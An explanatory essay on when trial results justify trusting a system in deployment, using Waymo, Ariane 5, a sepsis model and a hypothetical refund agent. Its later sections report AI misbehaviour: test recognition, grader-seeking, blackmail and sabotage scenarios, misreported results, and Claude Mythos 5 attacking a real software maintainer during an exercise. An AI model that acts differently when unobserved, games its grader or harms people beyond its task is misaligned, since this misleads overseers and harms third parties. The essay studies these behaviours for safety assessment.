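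Such software might still be extremely reliable, but nobody could know this until it had been in use for a very long time. One answer is to design the whole system so that it does not need near-perfect software. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they also needed separate safety mechanisms. On the same principle, a single command could shut off the Remote Agent.

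Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later wrote that their basic message still held, but that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. As those tests get longer, the main source of doubt shifts from the number of trials to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

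### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three ignores everything except the record itself. NASA's engineers could also draw on the thruster's physics and on their ground tests.

Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results. However, a convenient prior can make almost any system look safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) uses a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a few claims that the evidence can support, and the calculation assumes the least favorable prior that fits them.

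Return to the agent that should fail disastrously less than once in 100,000 tasks. Suppose that a review of its design, along with earlier tests, makes the shop 90% confident that the true rate is at most one in a million. In the least favorable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in a million and a 10% chance that it is just over one in 100,000. After n clean tasks, the shop's confidence that the agent meets its target is:

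0.9 × (1 − 10^−6)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 10^−6)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 10^−5)^n]

This reaches 95% after about 83,000 tasks instead of 300,000. If the shop were only 50% confident at the start, it would need about 327,000, so a weak prior doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed under such cautious assumptions.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* makes the same point about cars. The 2021 report concludes that strong earlier confidence could reduce the required test driving to a feasible amount. It adds that all the driving must use the same software version.

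This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the number of trials matters, but it does not refute Littlewood and Strigini, who had already considered prior beliefs. They showed that an assessor who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000, must be almost that confident before testing begins. For a thruster, that prior confidence can rest on physics and on engineers' measurements of worn parts. Developers of AI models that learn their behavior from data usually have much less to support such a strong prior.

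### What driverless cars have shown

Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence on this question for AI. They have frequent minor crashes and rare fatal ones, and US companies must report both to the government.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, estimated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and applying the rule of three to that rate gives a similar distance of 214 to 273 million miles.

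This seemed out of reach at the time. Even in 2020, Waymo had driven only a little over 20 million miles autonomously, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). By June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car.

But Waymo has not passed Kalra and Paddock's test. The test requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries in its safety data. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo states that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

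The evidence is strong for less severe crashes. Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, using police reports and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury figures for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It counts all crashes, regardless of fault.

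The counts in this table follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from those counts and treat the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

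These intervals cover only chance. If the correction for unreported crashes is wrong, the true reduction in injury crashes could lie outside them.

A clean record can mislead when it covers too few miles. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of the three cities. In Los Angeles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.04 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22. The Atlanta record therefore cannot rule out that Waymo's cars crash seriously more often than human drivers there.

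Other researchers have found large reductions too, with different methods:

- **Crash types.** *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues of 56.7 million Waymo miles. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.
- **Insurance claims.** *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for property damage were 88% lower than for human drivers, and claims for injuries were 92% lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.
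- **Crashes worth reporting.** The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the IIHS figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%.

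The IIHS study is valuable because Waymo did not run it, although the researchers had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied. Its results varied widely by city. In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate, while Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two figures are based on different sets of crashes, and Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive may explain some of the gap.

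IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for other companies. It found 50 crashes worth reporting for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but neither company had disclosed its mileage. Ten crashes could be a good or bad record, depending on how far the cars drove.

### Do minor crashes predict fatal ones?

If minor crashes reliably predicted fatal ones, researchers could estimate the death rate without waiting for enough deaths to measure it. They could count the minor crashes and multiply by the usual ratio of fatal to minor crashes. This works only if the two kinds of crash have similar causes and the ratio stays the same.

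About one in 61 of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 18 for the human drivers in its comparison. Applying the human share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, but there were three. With so few serious crashes, Waymo's share is uncertain. The human figures also correct for unreported injury crashes but not for unreported serious ones, though removing that correction would make the gap larger.

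Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. These made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. So far, predicting Waymo's serious crashes from its minor ones would have made it look more dangerous than it was.

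For another system, the error could go the other way. Suppose a car's software handled city traffic perfectly but failed to recognize an overturned truck at high speed. The car might have no minor crashes before its first fatal one. Minor crashes are useful for finding faults that can cause both small and large accidents, but they are little help in finding a fault that appears only in the worst situations.

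At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three or four fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record with no deaths would barely be enough to show an improvement. Waymo has therefore tested its software on simulated versions of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulations are accurate, this is more direct evidence about fatal crashes than a count of minor crashes. But the simulated crashes were all based on ones involving human drivers, so they cannot include the kinds that only software would cause.

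## What must stay the same for the evidence to carry over?

The rule of three assumes that conditions do not change. In practice, something nearly always changes after a trial, because the purpose of the trial is to let the system do something new. Anyone who relies on the results is therefore making an argument with three premises:

1. The system is the same as in the trial, in every respect that affects the results.
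2. Its tasks and surroundings are similar to those in the trial.
3. The safeguards that were there during the trial are still there.

If all three are true, the system should perform about as well as before. The main remaining doubt is whether the trial result was due to chance, which statistics can measure. If any of the three is false, the trial may still be useful, but applying its results requires a separate reason to think the difference does not matter.

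Safeguards are arguably part of a system's surroundings, but they deserve their own premise because people often remove them on purpose after a successful trial.

### Old software on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996 Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4.

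The software ran in a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. The failure happened in five steps:

1. One part of the software lined up the unit's sensors before launch. It served no purpose once the rocket had left the ground, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.
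2. This part calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number became much larger than engineers had expected.
3. The software tried to convert the number into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number did not fit, which caused an error.
4. The specification told the unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind, so it did. The backup had done the same about 0.05 seconds earlier.
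5. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a turn that had never happened, and the rocket broke up.

On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers kept the sensor software running after liftoff so that, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the sensors. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The Board presumes that the engineers left it in because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

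Leaving tested software unchanged is often a good rule, and the managers of Deep Space 1 followed it when they refused to patch the Remote Agent. But their decision was for a six-hour experiment, while Ariane 5 was about to fly a path that its software had never flown. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, but the flight conditions were different enough to destroy the rocket.

Ariane 4's flight path had also provided a safeguard that nobody recognized as one, and Ariane 5 lost it. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, judging that those values were physically limited or had a large margin. On Ariane 4, the flight path did keep horizontal speed within range.

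The backup unit did not help because its designers had planned for random hardware faults. If a part breaks in one unit, the same part in the other is probably fine, but a design error is in both units from the start.

Engineers could have found the problem on the ground. They had tested the unit in environments harsher than they expected on Ariane 5, but never with the rocket's countdown and flight path, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of both units. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

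The project originally planned to include the real units in those simulations but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The Board accepted the project's technical reasons as valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, blames the loss on poor system engineering and questions the Board's emphasis on software. On either view, the code did what its designers intended on Ariane 4, and nobody checked whether their assumptions held on Ariane 5. NASA was more careful with Dawn's power units. It ordered JPL to test them again even though it blamed their failures on the test setup.

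### One agent, many kinds of work

An AI agent can face very different tasks even within the same company and with the same users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents perform on its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

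An average completion rate is therefore of little use unless the mix of tasks stays the same. If 90% of a team's tasks were monitoring and 10% were writing this code, the agents would complete about 74% on their own. If the mix were reversed, the same agents would complete about 30%.

Progress is also hard to measure when the tasks change. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents over that time, so some of the increase could come from different tasks rather than better agents.

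Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, have a similar weakness. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into an index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of its employees, which none of them met. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but on Epoch's tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

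One reason is that a single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared earlier models from the same two companies. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but three points behind in software engineering. A company that used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the weaker one.

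Another reason is that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in an earlier round of Epoch's tests, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

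Success at hard tasks predicts success at easier ones much less reliably for an AI model than for a human employee. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call models "jagged" when they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They argue that developers should measure this unevenness directly.

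Epoch's practice is sensible. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch did not treat that success as a reason to hand over graphic design, where the same model produced a cluttered chart.

### The same model in another hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may develop sepsis. The first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital, so any difference in its results had to come from the hospitals, the patients or the way researchers measured success.

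Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Epic's fact sheet for its sepsis prediction model reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

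Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan team also left out warnings that came after a doctor had already acted, which may be correct but don't help anyone.

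The model also did poorly outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own data. That should help it fit local conditions, but it also means that two hospitals using version 2 do not have quite the same model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the other than it would be if the models were identical.

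The second version seems better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But results still varied a lot between institutions, and many alerts were false. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

Alerts can become less reliable even if the model works equally well in two places. Suppose it catches 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 15% of the others:

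| Patients with sepsis, out of 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 56 | about 140 | 29% |
| 20 | 16 | 147 | 10% |

Staff at the second hospital would see nine false alerts for every correct one. They might start to ignore the alerts, even though the model has no new flaws compared with the first hospital.

### Silent trials

A hospital can run a silent trial to check a model on its own patients without putting them at risk. The model makes predictions about current patients, but doctors and nurses do not see the predictions. Researchers later compare them with what happened.

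A silent trial can reveal problems that a test on old records would miss. For example, a record may list a blood test under the time a nurse took the sample, although the result arrived three hours later. A test on old records could then give the model a result before it would have been available in practice. In a silent trial, the model receives only the data that has already arrived.

The trial's main limit is that nobody acts on the predictions, so it can measure how many alerts would be false but not whether nurses would start ignoring them. Acting on alerts also changes what happens to patients. If a doctor treats an infection early because of an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning may look like a false one. So a hospital still needs a cautious trial in which some staff see the alerts.

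During the online shop's month of refund drafts, the clerk sees each draft before deciding, so the month is not quite a silent trial. A tired clerk may approve a doubtful draft just because it is there. The shop could get a cleaner comparison by having the clerk decide some complaints before seeing the agent's drafts.

### When the helpers leave

A good record may be partly due to the people who helped. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the OpenAI agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

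Suppose agents complete 70 of 100 tasks, with a person stepping in on 40 of those 70. If a manager sees the 70% success rate and removes the human help, the rate might fall to 30%. It might fall less, since the agents might have recovered by themselves on some of those 40 tasks, but the manager cannot tell how many from the record. The manager would need to count interventions as well as successes.

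Developers can avoid this problem by removing safeguards during the test. When OpenAI compared how often GPT-6 Astra and other models caused unwanted outcomes while using a computer, it turned off the automatic review and confirmation policy that its users normally have. If those protections work, the model should cause fewer unwanted outcomes in normal use than in that test. Removing safeguards is safe only when the test can do no damage, so it suits simulated tasks better than live ones.

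### What counts as the same AI system?

Engineers had a short list of what had to stay the same for evidence about the ion thruster's lifetime to carry over: the grids, the cathodes and the magnetic field.

An AI product has more parts that can change, and some of them can change overnight. The shop's refund agent has at least five:

| Part | What it is | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers | The developer replaces the model with a newer one |
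| Prompt | The shop's standing instructions | A manager adds a rule about holiday returns |
| Tools | Programs the agent can use, such as the order database | The database starts to include notes written by customers |
| Permissions | What the agent may do without asking | The shop raises the refund limit |
| Supervisors | The people who check its work | An experienced clerk leaves |

The change to the database might be the worst of these, though it looks the most harmless. A customer could write a note that looks like an instruction from the shop, and the agent might follow it.

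It is also harder to tell which differences matter for a language model. After the Ariane 5 accident, the Board recommended that engineers identify every assumption in their flight software about the values it would receive. That is hard but possible when people wrote the code. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote. No one can read through them to find the equivalent of the 32,767 limit, so developers mostly have to test the model to learn which differences matter.

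Epoch's results suggest how much a new version can matter. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on its work tasks. The tie did not hold for the next versions. In November, Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which again scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the update to Fable greatly improved its performance on this work, while the update to Astra barely helped.

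### Approving updates in advance

Medical device regulators regularly face this question. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is reasonable for a pacemaker but awkward for software that its developer wants to retrain every few months.

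In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which covers future updates before they exist. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three things:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including what result would count as good enough.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

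Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. Any other changes are subject to the usual rules.

A company might plan to retrain a sepsis model twice a year on new patients from the same hospitals. It would commit to testing each version on patients the model has not seen, and to releasing it only if it does at least as well as the old one at every hospital. The FDA could approve this plan once, but the company would have to apply again if it later wanted to use the model on children.

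The advantage of such a plan is that the company sets the pass mark before it knows the results, as NASA did for Deep Space 1, so it can't decide afterwards that a slightly worse model is good enough. The weakness is that the plan tests only for the differences its writers thought of. For example, Ariane 5's guidance unit met its specification, but the specification didn't include the rocket's flight path.

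### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. Anyone who relies on a trial in a safety case has to write down the premises that are usually left unstated.

Suppose the shop wants its agent to issue refunds overnight without approval, up to $50 each and $1,000 a night in total. The claim is that this will not cost the shop more than it can afford. The argument could go like this:

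1. **The worst night is affordable.** The payment system enforces both limits, so the agent cannot exceed them whatever it decides. Engineers tried to get around the limits and failed. A clerk reviews the refunds every morning and can switch the agent off, so a disaster should cost at most $1,000.
2. **Mistakes are rare.** In a month of 3,000 drafts for refunds of $50 or less, the clerk found 12 mistakes. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.65%. With 20 refunds of $50 a night, that is an average loss of at most $6.50.
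3. **The clerk was paying attention.** The manager mixed in another 50 drafts that were wrong on purpose, and the clerk caught 48.
4. **The results carry over.** The shop keeps the same model, prompt and tools. The agent handles only the kinds of complaint that were common in the trial, and leaves the rest for the morning.

The evidence for the last step has a gap, because the clerk approved every refund during the trial and nobody will at night. The shop counted mistakes before the clerk corrected them, so the drafts show what the agent would have decided alone, but not how customers will behave once they learn that no person is checking, or whether the agent acts differently when it can tell it is not being tested.

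The shop can narrow the gap with a second trial. For two weeks, the agent decides on refunds overnight, but the payment system holds the money until a clerk checks each one in the morning. If this trial also misses something, the $1,000 limit still applies. That limit does not depend on the agent's record carrying over, so it is the most reliable part of the case.

The table lists what the shop should do about this and other changes after the month of drafts.

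| Change | Why the old evidence may not hold | Repeat the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may make different mistakes, even if it is better on average | Yes, all of it. The shop can first run the 3,000 saved complaints through the new model to catch obvious problems cheaply |
| Refund limit raised from $50 to $500 | The trial had no refunds this large, and they are more tempting to fraudsters | Yes, for refunds above $50, with a clerk approving each one |
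| No human approval | Nobody stops a mistake before the money leaves | Yes, with payments held until morning |
| New rule in the prompt | It may affect complaints that have nothing to do with the rule | Run the saved complaints again, and repeat the full trial if unrelated decisions change |
| Refund limit lowered to $30 | The agent does less of what it already did, and each mistake costs less | No |

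If the shop raises the limit to $500, the first step of the argument also fails unless the nightly total stays at $1,000. If the shop raised the total in proportion, the worst night would cost $10,000, and it would have to check again whether it could afford that.

The shop should also make these changes one at a time. If it installs a new model, raises the limit and removes the clerk in the same week, and losses then rise, it will not know which change to undo. It should ask the developer for a fixed version of the model. Otherwise the developer could replace the model without warning, and the shop would be relying on a trial of an agent it no longer has.

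## Does an AI system behave the same way when the stakes are real?

Holding the agent's overnight payments until morning makes the shop's trial more realistic, but the agent might still act differently once the money really moves. NASA didn't have this problem with its thruster, because ions wear away a metal grid in the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it. The engineers only had to ask how closely a vacuum chamber resembled space. An AI model, however, reads its instructions and surroundings, which may contain clues that it is in a test.

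A model's conduct can depend on the stage of testing in three main ways.

| Cause | Definition | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Test recognition | The model can tell that someone is evaluating it, and acts differently when it does | Its conduct on the same task changes when researchers add or remove signs of a test |
| Reward-seeking | Training has taught the model to do what it expects its grader to reward, whatever users or developers want | It sides with the grader when the grader and the others want different things |
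| Opportunity | The chance to do harm, or people trying to cause it, appear only where there is something worth taking | It misbehaves in trials with realistic prizes, or its records show that only practical obstacles stopped it |

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize, but a model that always acts as if it is being graded could still pass them. A test can also mislead people if it lacks opportunities the model would have in real use, even if the model never recognizes a test. These three problems are separate from ordinary differences between tasks and sites, which can change a system's results even if nothing about the test affects its conduct.

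### How well models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) with the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use.

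The team scored the models by AUC, the measure researchers used for the sepsis model. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the best model scored 0.83 overall. On transcripts of agents at work, the top score was 0.95.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which can probably recognize tests even more reliably.

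These scores depend on how researchers ask. On two sets of work-like test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the conversations, but it did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the same conversations came from. Saying that a model either knows or does not know it is in a test may therefore be too simple.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested can show that it recognizes a test, but not whether it would consider the possibility unprompted during a task. Researchers can look for signs of that in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures may understate how often the model recognized a test, because it can do so without writing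 that down.

### When recognition changes conduct

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of the tasks that it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognizes 80% of tests, and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests. Developers would then see harm in 2% of tests, but users would see it in 8% of real tasks. In general, the test understates the danger by a factor of:

(1 − f) / (1 − h)

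Here h is the share of tests that the model recognizes, and f is the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. If h rose to 99%, developers would see harm in only 0.1% of tests, while the rate of harm in real tasks would stay at 8%.

In the worst case, a model that recognizes a test acts differently because of it, but many models recognize tests without acting much differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that tested 25 models for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model goes along with requests depending on whether it appears to be observed. Only five had a gap of more than 1%.

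Other experiments have found larger effects. In 2025, Anthropic put a Claude model in fictional situations where it could gain something by misbehaving. The model misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that believing the situation was real affected its behavior, but a more convincing scenario might have caused both the statement and the misconduct.

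Editing a model's reasoning is a better way to find out whether thoughts about being tested cause changes in its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes two studies that did this, with different results. In one, adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models took covert actions. In the other, similar edits had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

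The size of the effect probably depends on the model and on what the test measures. In one case described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

### Siding with the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. A grader, which may be a program or another AI model, scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader scores highly.

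*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly trained model that answered 4 when researchers asked it for a random odd number. They had left a stray block of data in view which indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

Reward-seeking is usually hard to see, because graders normally reward what users want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, therefore created a conflict over something harmless. In the programming language Python, a programmer can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The experiment had three steps:

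1. Train one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which imply that its grader rewards comprehensions, while its users or developers prefer loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents that imply the opposite.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

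If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored everyone's preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

The researchers measured this gap in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and found that it tended to grow as training went on. When the documents instead set users, developers and a fictional European regulation against one another, the gaps stayed close to zero. So training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

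The researchers then tried the method on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it could not finish its task without that tool. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. A good honesty score for such a model may show only that it expected the grader to reward honesty.

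To check the method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had deliberately trained to cheat its graders. Its gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favored.

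The measurement therefore seems sound, but it does not show how much reward-seeking occurs in the products people use. The experiment used versions of o3 from before safety training and forced a choice that may rarely come up in ordinary work.

The refund agent could have a similar fault. It may have learned to write drafts that a busy clerk will approve, rather than correct drafts. These are usually the same, so the shop could not tell from a month of approvals which kind the agent had learned to write. The manager could look for complaints where the two differ, such as a persuasive letter about an order the customer already returned, and check the agent's decisions against the order records.

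### Training on the test

Once a test reveals bad behavior, a developer can train the model on similar cases until it passes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined whether this fixes the underlying problem. They used three fictional scenarios in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

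They trained copies of the model on different sets of examples. Developers measure the size of such sets in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Examples used in training | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
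| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on this test, but training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. The model trained on giving advice did better on those audits too, even though its examples were much less like the test and contained far less text.

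After the thruster's first long test, NASA's engineers could address the problem directly by redesigning the worn parts. The blackmail scenario is only one example of a wider problem, so a developer can train a model not to blackmail in that scenario without fixing the wider problem, and then has one less way to detect it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

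The success of the advice examples is evidence that alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, can carry over to new situations. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. A model trained on examples that skipped this step misbehaved 19% of the time.

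The only way to know how far such training carries over is to test the model in situations it was not trained on. Anthropic (2026) did this in summer 2026 with models from six companies and found new kinds of failure in other simulated jobs.

### Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on and ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations.

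In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains the project into accepting it. The model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation was that it didn't know they were real and would have stopped if it had.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run:

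1. They went back to the moment before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary of their work so far, and the researchers used a summary of this kind.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet connection was real.
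3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model made up the responses from websites, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. They separately asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was outside the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued attacking or preparing to attack as often as before. With all 16 additions, it did so in 25 out of 25 runs, so the true rate is at least about 89%, with 95% confidence.

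The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs, which is alarming given the direct order, but the order prevented attacks far better than any number of facts about the victim.

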